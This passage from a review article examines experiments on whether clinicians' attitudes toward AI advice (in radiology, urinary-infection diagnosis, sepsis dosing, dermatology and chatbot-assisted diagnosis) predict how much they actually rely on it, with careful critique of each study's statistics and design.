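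The psychiatrists rated summaries 3.07 out of 5 with the AI label and 3.48 with the human one. Recommendations that followed clinical guidelines scored 3.13 with the AI label and 3.61 with the human one. When recommendations went against the guidelines, the label made no significant difference, and both versions scored below 2. Maslej and colleagues had expected psychiatrists to prefer the AI.

The experiment did not record what the psychiatrists would have prescribed, so it provides no evidence for or against a perception-behaviour gap. Unlike Dr. Johnson, the human adviser had been treating the patient and would know things about her that were not in the notes, so it was reasonable to give that person's recommendation more weight. Politeness towards a colleague could also have raised the human's ratings. Maslej and colleagues reasoned that trainees would be the most reluctant to criticise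 another psychiatrist, but found that the label affected trainees and senior staff about equally. They accept that this does not rule out social pressure.

Maslej and colleagues' results for individual questions may help explain the X-ray findings. The label had its largest effects on how useful psychiatrists found the summary, how much they agreed with the recommendation and how confident they would be in using either. It had less effect on their ratings of the summary's accuracy, and no significant effect on their ratings of whether it included the important information. For both of those ratings, they had to compare the summary with the full note. The researchers suggest that people fall back on a general impression of AI when they can answer a question without looking closely. A radiologist could likewise rate CHEST-AI from a general impression but would have to study the X-ray to make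 a diagnosis. This is a hypothesis from an exploratory analysis of a small sample, and the radiologists' record on wrong advice suggests they did not always look closely enough.

In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, licensed psychologists and psychotherapists rated psychological advice without knowing who had written it. They could not tell which advice came from an AI, and they rated the AI's advice as more empathetic on two of three measures. Yet nearly 94% preferred the advice they believed an expert had written. This is weaker evidence of bias than a randomised label would provide, because some participants may have liked a piece of advice first and inferred from its quality that a human expert wrote it.

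### An AI prediction against a urine test

*AI Adoption by Human Experts* (Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich, 2026) provides the clearest case of physicians discounting an AI, and it measured beliefs on a finer scale. The experiment recruited 372 physicians from more than a fifth of all primary care clinics in Denmark. The invitation described a questionnaire about treating infections and did not mention AI.

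Each physician considered six imaginary women with symptoms of a urinary tract infection. The physician first estimated the probability of a bacterial infection and decided whether to prescribe an antibiotic, then saw a positive or negative result and did both again. For 193 randomly chosen physicians, the result came from a dipstick, a strip that changes colour in urine when it detects signs of white blood cells. For the other 179, it came from a hypothetical AI tool that used the patient's medical records and dipstick result to predict what a laboratory culture would show. These physicians were asked to assume that the tool had clinical approval.

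Both groups read that their result had a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 60%. In other words, 80% of patients with an infection test positive, and 60% of patients without one test negative. These figures determine how far a physician should change an estimate. Take 1,000 patients and a starting estimate of 50%, so that 500 have an infection and 500 do not:

- Of the 500 with an infection, 400 test positive and 100 test negative.
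- Of the 500 without one, 200 test positive and 300 test negative.

Of the 600 people who test positive, 400 are infected, so a positive result raises the probability of infection from 50% to 67%. Of the 400 who test negative, 100 are infected, so a negative result lowers it from 50% to 25%. The negative result should therefore move the estimate further, by 25 percentage points rather than 17. The calculation is the same whether the result comes from a strip or an algorithm.

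The physicians' estimates moved by 18.5 percentage points on average after a dipstick result and by 7.6 points less after an AI result, a reduction of 41%. Much of the difference came from physicians who hardly used the AI. Huang and colleagues counted physicians as non-adopters if their estimate moved by less than three points in at least four of the six cases. By that definition, 34.1% were non-adopters of the AI and 6.7% were non-adopters of the dipstick.

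The rest of the shortfall was in how physicians responded to negative results. Huang and colleagues calculated how much weight physicians gave each kind of result, where 1 is the correct weight under probability theory. Physicians gave dipstick results a weight of 1.07 when positive and 1.12 when negative, and AI results a weight of 0.87 when positive and 0.55 when negative. At these weights, a negative dipstick result lowers a starting estimate of 50% to about 23%, while an equally accurate negative AI result lowers it only to about 35%. Positive results raise it to similar levels, 68% for the dipstick and 65% for the AI.

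Even physicians who did use the AI gave too little weight to its negative results, though they responded to its positive results at least as strongly as dipstick users did to theirs. General distrust would have weakened both responses. Huang and colleagues think these physicians lacked a rule for interpreting the AI's results. Medical training teaches that a negative result on a highly sensitive test helps to rule a disease out, and Danish physicians know to apply this to the dipstick. Without a familiar rule for the AI, they adjusted their judgments about equally far after positive and negative results. Part of the 41% may therefore reflect inexperience with a new kind of result rather than a low opinion of AI.

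The discount had some effect on treatment. When physicians had planned to prescribe an antibiotic, a negative dipstick led them to cancel it in 40% of cases, and a negative AI result was about 15 percentage points less likely to do so. After a positive result, prescribing did not differ significantly between the two sources. The patients were imaginary and had no true diagnosis, so the decisions cannot be judged right or wrong. The experiment therefore shows under-use of the AI only relative to its stated accuracy.

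### Did scepticism explain who ignored the AI?

After the six cases, Huang and colleagues asked the physicians to describe in their own words what they had considered in deciding whether to use the result. In the AI group, those who expressed scepticism about the tool or complained that they could not see how it worked were more likely to have ignored it. Those who mentioned its accuracy, or that it used more data than they had, were more likely to have used it. Age, sex and familiarity with generative AI did not predict who ignored the tool. Physicians whose clinics made more use of video consultations and microscopes were more likely to have used it.

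Here the physicians' words and behaviour largely agreed, but the agreement would be more convincing if they had stated their views beforehand. Someone who has just disregarded an AI six times will naturally explain the decision in a way that fits. The physicians' scepticism may have caused their behaviour, or they may have offered it afterwards as a justification.

The physicians probably did not discount the AI to avoid counting the same facts twice, which could have justified giving it less weight. The AI drew on medical records, and the physicians already knew some of what those records would contain, such as whether the patient had diabetes. In a second stage of the experiment, they saw three more patients with both an AI result and a dipstick result. Some were told that the AI had already taken the dipstick into account, and others that the two results were independent. The first group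 should have changed their assessments less, but both groups changed them by almost exactly the same amount. Physicians who did not allow for the overlap when told about it had probably not been allowing for it earlier.

### Why the X-ray and urine experiments disagree

Radiologists rated the AI's advice lower, but their diagnoses did not clearly change. Danish physicians gave the AI's advice less weight in their estimates and, to some extent, in their prescriptions. The specialties and tasks differed, but three features of the experiments themselves could explain much of the contrast.

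One difference is the outcome each experiment measured. The X-ray experiment recorded only whether physicians accepted or rejected a diagnosis, so it could not detect a shift in belief too small to reverse that decision. The Danish results show how this can happen within a single experiment. Suppose two physicians both start with a 50% estimate of the probability of infection. The first prescribes an antibiotic when the estimate is above 60%, and would do so after either positive result, because a positive dipstick raises the estimate to 68% and a positive AI result raises it to 65%. The second has a threshold of 30%, and would not prescribe after a negative dipstick, which lowers the estimate to 23%, but would still prescribe after a negative AI result, which lowers it only to 35%. A study that recorded only prescriptions after positive results would have found no significant sign that physicians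 treated the AI differently from the dipstick.

The experiments also differed in whether physicians made a judgement before seeing the advice. The Danish physicians gave a number before they saw the AI's result, and they could ignore the result by giving the same number again. The X-ray physicians saw the advice alongside the image and had to come up with and type in their own diagnosis to reject it. *Investigating physician trust in AI systems*, a post by the X-ray team about the 2021 experiment, notes that doctors often ask a colleague only after reviewing a case themselves. Advice from an automated system may instead lead them to look for findings that confirm it. That would increase reliance under both labels and could reduce the label's effect. None of these experiments varied the order, so its effect on the response to an AI label is a guess.

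The comparison also differed. Gaube and colleagues compared the AI with a radiologist whom the participants had never met, so physicians in both groups had to rely on the instructions to know how competent the adviser was. Huang and colleagues compared it with a test that Danish physicians use routinely. Their 41% therefore combines any reluctance to use an AI with any reluctance to use something new. Physicians might have given just as little weight to an unfamiliar laboratory test with the same stated accuracy, but the experiment had no third group with such a test to separate the two.

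## Studies that compare clinicians' attitudes with their decisions

Several research teams have measured both the attitudes and the decisions of the same clinicians, which makes it possible to check whether those with the lowest opinion of AI also follow it least. They report correlations from almost zero to modest.

### Sepsis doses and the doctors' view of AI

In the 2023 sepsis experiment, Nagendran and colleagues showed each of the 86 intensive care doctors 16 patients on a computer, the first four for practice. The doctor chose two doses for the next hour, one of intravenous fluid and one of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. For some patients, the doctor received no advice. For others, the doctor saw a chart of the doses other doctors had given to similar patients, a dose recommended by an AI, or the AI's dose with an explanation listing the five patient characteristics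 that contributed most to it. The AI was a real system trained on the records of 17,083 patients in Boston.

The doctors did not give a dose before seeing the advice, so the researchers compared different doctors treating the same patient. When doctors saw the AI's dose, their fluid doses differed by an average of 90 millilitres an hour from those of doctors who saw no advice. The average difference was 85 millilitres an hour when the AI's dose came with an explanation, and 70 when doctors saw their colleagues' doses instead. Only the two differences involving AI advice were statistically significant.

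Differences in either direction count, so ordinary disagreement between doctors would produce some difference even if every doctor ignored the advice. In the team's later simulation, a doctor's fluid dose before any advice was 217 millilitres an hour from the group average. The 70 millilitres for colleagues' doses was statistically indistinguishable from no effect. The AI did influence the doctors, but probably by much less than 90 millilitres.

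The size of the shift is also a poor guide to how a typical doctor responded. When the recommended dose was higher than the doctors' usual one, their doses varied more. This would happen if some doctors raised the dose and others ignored the advice, though larger doses may vary more anyway. Opinions also varied. The doctors' stated likelihood of using such a system was low on average, but the standard deviation was about 1, so some must have answered 3 or higher.

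### What a correlation of 0.08 rules out

Before seeing any patients, the doctors answered four questions about their enthusiasm for AI. Nagendran and colleagues combined the answers into one score and compared it with the distance between each doctor's dose and the AI's. More enthusiastic doctors ended up slightly closer to the AI's dose, but neither correlation was statistically significant (−0.078 for fluid and −0.074 for the vasopressor). The researchers suggest that doctors may all accept AI advice to a similar degree, or that acceptance depends more on the patient than on the doctor.

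With a correlation this small, knowing how a doctor felt about AI would have been almost no help in predicting how close that doctor's next prescription would be to the AI's. The published p-value is consistent with a calculation over about 516 decisions, six for each doctor, which gives a 95% confidence interval from about −0.16 to 0.01. The true interval is somewhat wider, because six decisions by one doctor are not independent of one another. Even at −0.16, attitude would account for less than 3% of the variation in distance from the AI's dose.

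Enthusiasts and sceptics may still have different habits, because much of the variation in distance between the doctors' doses and the AI's came from the choice of patients. The researchers deliberately included some patients for whom the AI's dose matched usual practice and others for whom it did not, so a doctor who ignored the AI would have chosen a dose close to its recommendation for some patients and far from it for others.

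If lasting differences between doctors accounted for a tenth of the variation in distance from the AI's dose, a correlation of 0.25 between doctors' attitudes and their usual distance would shrink to 0.25 × √0.1, or about 0.08, across single decisions. The experiment found a correlation of that size. By the same calculation, the 0.16 at the edge of the interval could reflect a correlation of about 0.5 between doctors. The one-tenth is a guess, but the share is unlikely to be large. The experiment therefore rules out a strong link between attitude and single decisions, but attitude could still be moderately related to how far a doctor usually departs from the AI's dose.

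### Opinions of the AI's explanations

After the experiment, the doctors rated how useful they had found the explanations. These ratings did not correlate with how closely the doctors had followed the advice that came with explanations, and Nagendran and colleagues concluded that self-reports are a questionable way to evaluate explanations.

The average ratings suggest that, as a group, the doctors' self-reports matched their prescriptions. Doctors in training rated the explanations 2.22 out of 5 and senior doctors 1.97, and some commented that the listed characteristics made no physiological sense. Consistent with these low ratings, adding the explanation to the AI's dose made no detectable difference to prescriptions. The correlation was also a poor test of individual self-reports, because it used the distance between the prescribed dose and the AI's dose. A doctor could follow the AI's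 dose closely for reasons unrelated to the explanation and then truthfully call the explanation useless.

The 2024 eye-tracking simulation is even less informative. The 19 doctors each assessed six patients, four with safe AI advice and two with unsafe advice, and saw four kinds of explanation at once on a large television screen. Nagendran and colleagues found that the doctors looked at the AI's screen more often when the advice was unsafe, an average of 962 times against 704. Nearly all the extra looks went to the recommendation. Looks at each explanation rose from 75 to 94, but the increase was not significant, and the researchers calculated that they had too few doctors to detect one.

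The same problem affects the lack of a significant correlation between rated usefulness and looking. With 19 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.46 to be statistically significant. If the true figure were 0.3, a study of this size would miss it about three times in four. The doctors also rated the explanations highly, at an average of 3.2 on a scale from 0 to 4, so the study provides no evidence about doctors who dislike a tool and use it anyway. They did pay more attention to unsafe advice, which is some evidence that they were checking it.

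### Nurses who accepted half of the wrong advice

The gap between ratings and decisions seems widest in *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, which Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses published in October 2026. They used a paid online panel to recruit 59 nurses and nine physicians, who reported their own professions. Each participant read 21 short cases with an AI's diagnosis and recommendation, and accepted or rejected each recommendation. Ten recommendations were right and 11 were deliberately wrong. On the same screen, participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they trusted the recommendation, how transparent they found it and how likely they were to act on it. The trust score was the average of these three ratings. Participants then learned whether the recommendation was right and won or lost ten points.

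After adjustment for other factors, trust scores were 0.77 points lower for wrong recommendations than for right ones (95% confidence interval 0.51 to 1.04). Yet participants accepted half of the wrong recommendations, 374 of 748. The first four recommendations were right and the fifth was wrong. In one of the two groups, the average trust score fell from 5.38 to 3.56 at the fifth recommendation, before anyone had learned that it was wrong. Sixteen of the 34 people in that group accepted it.

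These figures conflict less than they seem to. In cases that participants found fairly easy, the study's statistical model implies an average trust score of about 4.8 for right recommendations and 4.0 for wrong ones. The midpoint of the scale is 4, so the wrong advice got a neutral rating on average.

Participants distinguished right advice from wrong more sharply in their decisions than in their ratings. The 0.77-point gap in ratings is 0.42 standard deviations. Participants accepted 84% of the right recommendations, and a drop of the same size would have put acceptance of the wrong ones at about 71%, but they accepted only 50%. The comparison is rough, because the 0.42 comes from an adjusted model and the acceptance rates do not, but it gives no sign that participants noticed the errors and then failed to act on them.

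The study recorded both a trust rating and a decision on the same recommendation 1,378 times, so it could have tested for a gap directly. Choudhury and colleagues did not compare the ratings with the decisions within participants, and they say their results do not show that anyone recognised an error before accepting it. About 253 trust scores were 2 or lower, and participants actively rejected 436 recommendations, so it is possible that every low score went with a rejection or that many went with an acceptance.

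Other features of the design limit what the 50% means:

- The AI was wrong in more than half the cases, so a participant who rejected everything would have beaten one who accepted everything. No hospital would keep such a tool, and feedback after every case gave participants an unusual chance to learn how bad it was.
- One of the three ratings in the trust score asked how likely the participant was to act on the recommendation. This comes close to asking about the decision itself, and it should make trust and behaviour look more alike than they are.
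- One group had 45 seconds for each case, and the researchers counted 50 unrecorded answers as rejections. Without these, acceptance of wrong advice rises only slightly, to 52%, but rejection of right advice falls from 16% to 13%.
- Participants gave no diagnosis of their own first. Nurses do not usually make the diagnosis in primary care, and many may have had no firm view to set against the AI's.

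The study also bears on how well a general survey can predict trust in individual AI recommendations. Participants' trust in AI before the experiment had no clear relationship with their trust in the recommendations once the statistical model accounted for other factors. Participants who expressed a stronger wish to use AI in their practice tended to trust the recommendations more, and each extra point on the five-point scale for that wish went with a trust score 0.39 points higher.

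### Dermatologists who kept their own answers

Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, observed nearly the opposite behaviour. They recruited 223 dermatologists with an average of more than 15 years' experience, mostly through the German professional association. For each of 24 images of skin lesions, the dermatologists placed a slider between "definitely benign" and "definitely malign", then saw the AI's position on the same scale and could move the slider. The instructions gave the AI's accuracy as 80%, and it was wrong on five of the 24 images.

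Dermatologists changed to the right answer in 139 of the 1,384 cases (10%) where their first answer was wrong and the AI was right. They kept the right answer in 487 of the 569 cases (86%) where their first answer was right and the AI was wrong. Their average accuracy rose by one percentage point, to 65%. Anyone who had always copied the AI would have scored 79%.

Part of this apparent resistance to the AI comes from the scoring. Küper and colleagues counted positions near the middle of the slider as wrong, so a dermatologist who followed the AI's advice partway, moving from "probably benign" to "unsure" about a cancer, was still marked wrong. But the average weight of advice, which does count partial moves, was also only about 0.1, so the dermatologists did make little use of the AI.

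They were also no better at choosing when to follow the advice. They abandoned a right answer for wrong advice in 14% of the relevant cases, slightly more often than they corrected a wrong answer after right advice. The two percentages come from different sets of cases, so they are not strictly comparable. Still, the 86% of cases in which they kept a right answer despite wrong advice reflects a general reluctance to change answers much more than an ability to spot the AI's errors.

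After viewing the images, the dermatologists answered five questions about their trust in this system. Those who trusted it more had moved further towards its advice, and were more likely to have corrected their own mistakes and to have given up right answers. The paper reports that trust explained 24% of the variation in correcting mistakes and 21% of the variation in giving up right answers, but its test statistics imply about 6% and 4%. The larger figures seem to be the correlations, roughly 0.24 and −0.21, misreported as shares of variation.

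A correlation of 0.24 (95% confidence interval about 0.11 to 0.36) is modest but clearly above zero. The true link may be stronger, because each dermatologist had on average only six chances to correct a mistake and fewer than three to resist a wrong suggestion, which makes both tendencies hard to measure. But the dermatologists rated the system after using it, so someone who had ignored it on 24 images may have given it a low rating to match. The Danish physicians may likewise have fitted their reasons for disregarding the AI to what they had already done.

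As one would expect, dermatologists with more years in practice trusted and relied on the system less. They were not significantly more accurate, so better results did not clearly justify their greater reliance on their own judgement.

An older pilot study gave the same kind of task to doctors who knew less about it. In *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights*, Micocci, Borsci and colleagues (2021) asked 50 general practitioners, most with less than five years' experience, to diagnose ten skin lesions before and after seeing the output of a fictitious AI. The output was wrong for two lesions, and the share of correct diagnoses for those two fell from 46% to 22% after the doctors saw it. The doctors must therefore have given up at least half of their correct answers, compared with 14% among the dermatologists.

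These general practitioners rated their trust in AI support for skin lesions at 61% on average. They had not claimed to distrust AI, so the result shows over-reliance, not a perception-behaviour gap. Only about 10% resisted the wrong advice. Regular use of a dermatoscope, a magnifier for examining skin, distinguished this group from the rest more clearly than general readiness to trust did. Three of the researchers worked for Skin Analytics, a company that develops AI for detecting skin cancer.

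### Trust and reliance among lay people

Researchers can recruit more lay people than clinicians, and lay people's trust usually predicts some of their behaviour. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, asked 199 online workers to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in each photographed meal. A simulated AI made suggestions and was wrong a quarter of the time. The workers rated their trust with one question after each set of meals.

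Participants who trusted the AI more were more likely to follow it when it named the wrong ingredient, but trust did not predict whether they followed it when it named the right one. A plausible reason is that some people who agreed with the right advice would have found the ingredient unaided, whatever they thought of the AI. Trust also did not predict agreement with the AI's complete suggestion (the ingredient and its replacement), whether right or wrong.

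*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports a stronger relationship between trust and use in a fact-checking experiment with 208 people. Participants read a claim, an AI's verdict and the supporting evidence, then decided whether to use the verdict or do more research. They used correct verdicts 73% of the time and incorrect ones 36% of the time. The trust they rated at the end correlated at 0.425 with how often they used the AI's verdict. A doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, reprints the paper, so the 0.425 there is the same result.

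The paper also reports a negative correlation between trust and use of the AI in each of its three groups, at −0.35, −0.17 and −0.35. These figures conflict with the positive correlation of 0.425 for the whole sample, because three negative correlations can combine into a positive one only if the groups differ a lot in both trust and use, and these groups did not. The three figures average −0.29, which is the correlation the paper gives between trust and use of the *evidence*. The group figures most likely belong to that comparison, in which case the 0.425 stands. That would also fit the participants' comments, since people who distrusted the AI said they had to check its claims.

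The 0.425 probably overstates how well trust would predict a medical decision. In early tests, the researchers asked people whether each claim was true, but participants often ignored the AI and read the evidence. The researchers then asked whether to use the AI's verdict instead. Answering that question is close to stating trust in the AI again, whereas a doctor choosing a dose is answering a question about the patient.

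*Personalized to Persuade* (2026) measured several dimensions of people's trust in a conversational AI and whether they changed a decision after talking to it. Only trust in the AI's competence predicted reliance, and only weakly, with a standardised coefficient of 0.21 after controlling for the person's first choice. A questionnaire that combines trust in competence with trust in warmth or good intentions could therefore understate how strongly trust in competence predicts reliance.

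Küper and colleagues compared their dermatologists with lay people who had assigned paintings to art periods in an earlier experiment by two of the team. The dermatologists trusted the AI less. They also relied on it less, correcting fewer of their mistakes with its help and keeping more of their right answers. Trust may not have caused the difference in reliance, because the groups also differed in task, expertise and stakes. Lay people, for example, may have less knowledge of their own to fall back on.

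### Where a gap appears and where it does not

| Study | What clinicians rated | Own answer first? | What they did | Link between rating and behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nagendran and colleagues, 2023 | AI in general, before the task | No | Doses shifted with AI advice | About −0.08 with distance from the AI's dose |
| Choudhury and colleagues | Each recommendation | No | Accepted 50% of wrong advice and 84% of right advice | Not tested |
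| Küper and colleagues | The system, after the task | Yes | Took up right advice in 10% of relevant cases and wrong advice in 14% | About 0.24 with following right advice |
| Micocci and colleagues | AI support, before the task | Yes | Gave up at least half of their right answers | No clear difference in readiness to trust |

Neither the two studies that seem to show a gap nor the X-ray experiment by Gaube and colleagues collected clinicians' own answers first. Without a first answer, reliance can look higher than it was, and asking for one may itself lower reliance. Either effect would produce a gap in studies without a first answer and shrink it in studies with one, so comparing separate experiments cannot show which is responsible. The general practitioners show that clinicians may still follow the advice after giving a first answer, but this group had not expressed much distrust to begin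 with.

Expertise in the exact task probably matters more than being a clinician. The dermatologists and the general practitioners both judged skin lesions and saw wrong advice after giving their own answers, but the dermatologists abandoned far fewer of their correct answers. The nurses in the pilot study were even further from their normal work. People who cannot easily judge a case may doubt the AI's advice and still accept it because they have nothing better to go on. This is a more ordinary situation than distrusting advice one knows to be wrong. The sepsis experiment fits this explanation less well, since its doctors were specialists and still changed their decisions. But nobody knows the best dose of fluid for a given patient, so they had less reason than the dermatologists to think their own answers were right.

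The advice also took different forms, as the dermatologists saw only a mark on a scale, while the nurses read a diagnosis and recommendation in words. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) found that a conversation with an AI persuaded lay people much more than a one-line hint giving its answer. In their experiments, people who never learned the correct answers followed an assistant that was always wrong about as readily as one that was always right. A written recommendation is presumably less persuasive than a conversation, but it gives a clinician more to agree with than a mark does.

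The correlations of 0.08 for the intensive care doctors and 0.24 for the dermatologists may reflect much the same weak relationship. Küper and colleagues compared each dermatologist's trust with an average over many images, which reduces the influence of any single case, while Nagendran and colleagues compared attitudes with single prescriptions. If lasting differences between clinicians again account for a tenth of the variation, the dermatologists' correlation would fall to about 0.09 for single decisions. The dermatologists also rated the system they had just used, while the intensive care doctors gave their views on AI in general.

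## Experiments that try to make clinicians more or less sceptical

The dermatologists who trusted the AI more also followed it somewhat more, but trust may not have been the cause. Less experienced doctors, for example, may both trust an AI more and need its help more. An experiment can test whether trust matters by making some randomly chosen clinicians more sceptical and checking whether their decisions change. It also has to show that they became more sceptical. Otherwise, if a lecture on the dangers of AI leaves decisions unchanged, the reason could be that attitudes don't influence decisions or that the lecture didn't change attitudes.

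### Videos for and against AI

Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, tried to change attitudes to AI with short videos. They recruited 92 radiologists, about two-thirds from Iran and the rest from Europe, and randomly divided them between two studies. Everyone read the same 15 mammograms and chose a BI-RADS category for each breast, making 30 decisions each. Clicking a button revealed suggestions that the radiologists believed came from a real AI. Eight of the 30 suggestions were deliberately wrong, six by one category and two by two categories.

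The first study varied how much of the AI's supposed reasoning the radiologists could see, while the second used videos to try to change their attitudes. One group watched a video about the potential of AI in diagnosis, one about its pitfalls and one about both, and a fourth group watched no video. Experts in medical AI and imaging presented the facts in the videos.

Across both studies, radiologists chose the correct category 78% of the time when the AI's suggestion was right and 28% of the time when it was wrong. Their errors tended to go in the same direction as the AI's. When the AI's category was too low, 73% of the radiologists' choices were too low, and when it was too high, 58% of their choices were too high. Diagnostic errors did not differ significantly between the video groups, and the radiologists' decisions followed both right and wrong suggestions in all four.

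The article reports no check that the videos changed anyone's attitude, so this result is weak evidence that attitudes hardly matter. The main text does not say how many radiologists watched each video. If the 92 radiologists were spread evenly over the seven groups in the two studies, each group had about 13. With eight wrong suggestions per person, the difference between two such groups in how often they resisted wrong advice would have a margin of error of at least 12 percentage points.

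The study may also have compared the video groups by average error, which could not show whether one group followed the AI more than another. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues report average errors of 0.05 and 0.06 categories for radiologists with less and more experience of AI. Since 36% of all decisions were wrong by at least one category, averages this small are possible only if readings that were too high cancelled out readings that were too low. The AI's own errors also balanced out, so a radiologist who copied all eight of its wrong suggestions would have an average error of zero on those decisions, the same as one who got all eight right.

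Some of the more detailed results hint at an effect. Radiologists sometimes looked at a correct suggestion and then chose a lower category, and 96% of these decisions came from people who had not seen the positive video. With equal groups, the expected share would be about 86%. But correct decisions made without looking at the AI's suggestion were rare in both the positive group (1%) and the negative group (6%), and more common in the group that saw both sides (25%). If the negative video had put people off the AI, those who watched it should have skipped the AI's suggestions more often than those who watched the positive one. In groups this small, the habits of two or three people could produce either pattern.

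Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues suggest that a general message about AI was too weak to outweigh the images, heatmaps and suggestions on the screen, especially since 71% of the radiologists had never used such a tool. That is plausible, but even a video that changed clinicians' trust might have changed their decisions too little for the study to detect. Suppose the correlation of 0.24 among the dermatologists was entirely due to trust influencing reliance. A video that shifted trust by half a standard deviation would then shift reliance by only 0.12 standard deviations. An experiment would need about 1,100 clinicians in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that shift.

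### Explanations that lowered trust

Ewals, Heesterbeek and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists’ Trust*, measured trust and found that it fell in one group. Twenty physicians from seven Dutch hospitals, nearly all radiologists or radiologists in training, each examined seven CT scans for lung nodules, small spots that can be early cancer. For each scan, they reported the nodules they found, the probability of cancer and when the patient should be seen again. They then saw the output of a real AI and could revise all three.

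Half the physicians also saw an explanation listing each nodule's size, solidity, margins and location. The researchers also varied the introductory tutorial, with one version presenting the AI's strengths and weaknesses and the other adding questions with feedback. Combining the two variations made four groups of five physicians.

The physicians answered 12 questions about their trust in the AI before the tutorial, after it and at the end. Between the second and third questionnaires, trust fell significantly among the ten who saw explanations but did not change significantly among the other ten. The difference between the two changes was significant (p = 0.03). Some physicians had noticed that the AI gave different cancer predictions for nodules with similar characteristics. This was understandably puzzling, because the AI had not produced the explanations. Unknown to the physicians, two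 expert radiologists had described the nodules by hand.

After seeing the AI's output, physicians changed their nodule count in 27 of the 140 assessments, their estimate of the probability of cancer in 32 and their follow-up advice in 12. Neither the explanations nor the type of tutorial significantly affected any of these numbers. Trust fell without a detectable fall in reliance, which resembles a perception-behaviour gap.

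However, the experiment was too small to show that reliance stayed the same. Ewals and colleagues designed it to detect a difference as large as 30% versus 10%, assuming that each physician's decisions would be almost independent of one another. But about 20% of the variation in whether physicians changed their estimate of the probability of cancer came from lasting differences between physicians, so by a standard formula the 140 assessments were worth only about 64 independent ones. To produce a significant result, the explanations would have had to change the revision rate by about 21 percentage points, for example from 33% to 12%. Physicians changed their follow-up advice, the decision that matters most to the patient, so rarely that even a split of nine changes in one group and three in the other would not have been significant.

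The timing also weakens the comparison. The last trust questionnaire came after the seventh scan, but the count of revisions starts with the first. If the physicians lost trust gradually as they noticed inconsistencies, they made many of their decisions before their trust had fallen far. The explanations could also have made particular recommendations more convincing while making the AI as a whole seem less reliable. Ewals and colleagues had expected explanations to increase the use of the AI's advice.

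After the tutorials, the physicians' average score on an 11-question test of what the AI could and could not do rose from 5.7 to 8.6, but their trust in it did not change significantly. Teaching clinicians about a tool's limits may therefore do little to change their trust in it. All the physicians received a tutorial, so the experiment does not show whether the added knowledge changed how they used the AI.

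### Trained physicians and a chatbot's mistakes

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in Pakistan of physicians with much longer training. All 44 had completed a 20-hour course on what large language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and for each case they could consult a recommendation from ChatGPT-4o along with conventional sources. The trial randomly assigned half the physicians to receive unaltered recommendations and the other half to receive a set with deliberate errors in three of the six. The trial's registry entry, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, describes the errors as subtle but identifiable by trained doctors.

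Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which group each participant was in. They gave credit for plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, and sensible next steps. Participants who received unaltered recommendations averaged 84.9%, and those who received some flawed recommendations averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. On the leading diagnosis, the first group averaged 90.5% and the second 76.1%.

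These averages cover all six cases, although only three contained errors. If the errors did not affect performance on the other three, the unadjusted gap of 11.6 points equals about 23 points on the flawed cases. *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, in NEJM Clinician, reports that consulting ChatGPT was optional and only about 70% of participants did so. The effect on physicians who read a flawed recommendation may therefore have been larger. As in the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, the gap includes both the harm from bad advice and the benefit lost by not getting good advice.

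Physicians in the trial were still misled by a chatbot's errors after 20 hours of training, but the trial cannot show whether the training helped. Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Trust or Verify?* (2025), another registration of the trial, specifies that all participants would be trained before being randomly assigned to a group, so there were no untrained physicians for comparison. Untrained physicians might have lost the same 14 points, or more. A related trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, also recruited only trained physicians.

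The trial also does not show whether the physicians distrusted the chatbot, because its two registered outcomes are scores for reasoning and for the final diagnosis. A course that teaches people to write good prompts as well as to check the answers could easily make them trust the chatbot more.

### General warnings

The clearest evidence that a warning can change decisions comes from people without medical training. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, asked participants to imagine they were clinicians diagnosing an invented disease by judging whether a tissue sample had more dark or light cells. An AI labelled each of 60 samples positive or negative and was wrong on ten, all with the same 40/60 mixture of dark and light cells.

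In the first experiment, 175 students received different information about the AI. Students told nothing about its accuracy misclassified 29% of the samples on which the AI was wrong, compared with 20% among those who read that 80% of its recommendations were correct and 13% among those who read that 20% were wrong. The difference between the last two groups was not significant, although Vicente and Matute conclude that emphasising errors works better than emphasising accuracy. The only significant difference was between the students told about the 20% error rate and those told nothing, and only in the second half of the samples with AI advice.

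The second experiment, with 198 adults recruited online, tested a vaguer warning that AI systems "are not infallible" and can be biased. When the AI was wrong, participants who read the warning misclassified about 17% of samples, compared with about 30% for participants who did not read it. The warning did not seem to increase errors when the AI was right. On the most comparable of those samples, both groups misclassified about 6%.

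The task was easy enough that participants could tell by looking when the AI was wrong, so the warning only had to get them to check. A radiologist may examine an ambiguous shadow carefully and still not know whether the AI is right. Even in this easy task, AI-assisted participants in a third experiment made more errors than people working without an AI, despite the warning.

It is also unclear whether the warning worked by lowering trust. Participants who followed more of the wrong advice later reported more trust in medical AI, with correlations of 0.37 and 0.35 in the first two experiments. But for those experiments, Vicente and Matute do not report whether warned participants trusted AI less than the others. The warning could instead have made people more attentive. Knowing roughly how often the AI erred was not enough to prevent mistakes. The students who were told nothing estimated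 its error rate at 22% on average, closer to the true 17% than the other two groups' estimates, but they misclassified the most samples when it was wrong.

Vicente and Matute describe an earlier experiment by Kim and Song in which participants worked on a desert survival puzzle with an AI's advice. Telling participants either that the AI was 80% accurate or that it had a 20% error rate lowered their stated trust and made them less likely to accept its recommendations. This would be expected if trust drives reliance, but the information could also have affected trust and reliance separately.

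### Cues about the case at hand

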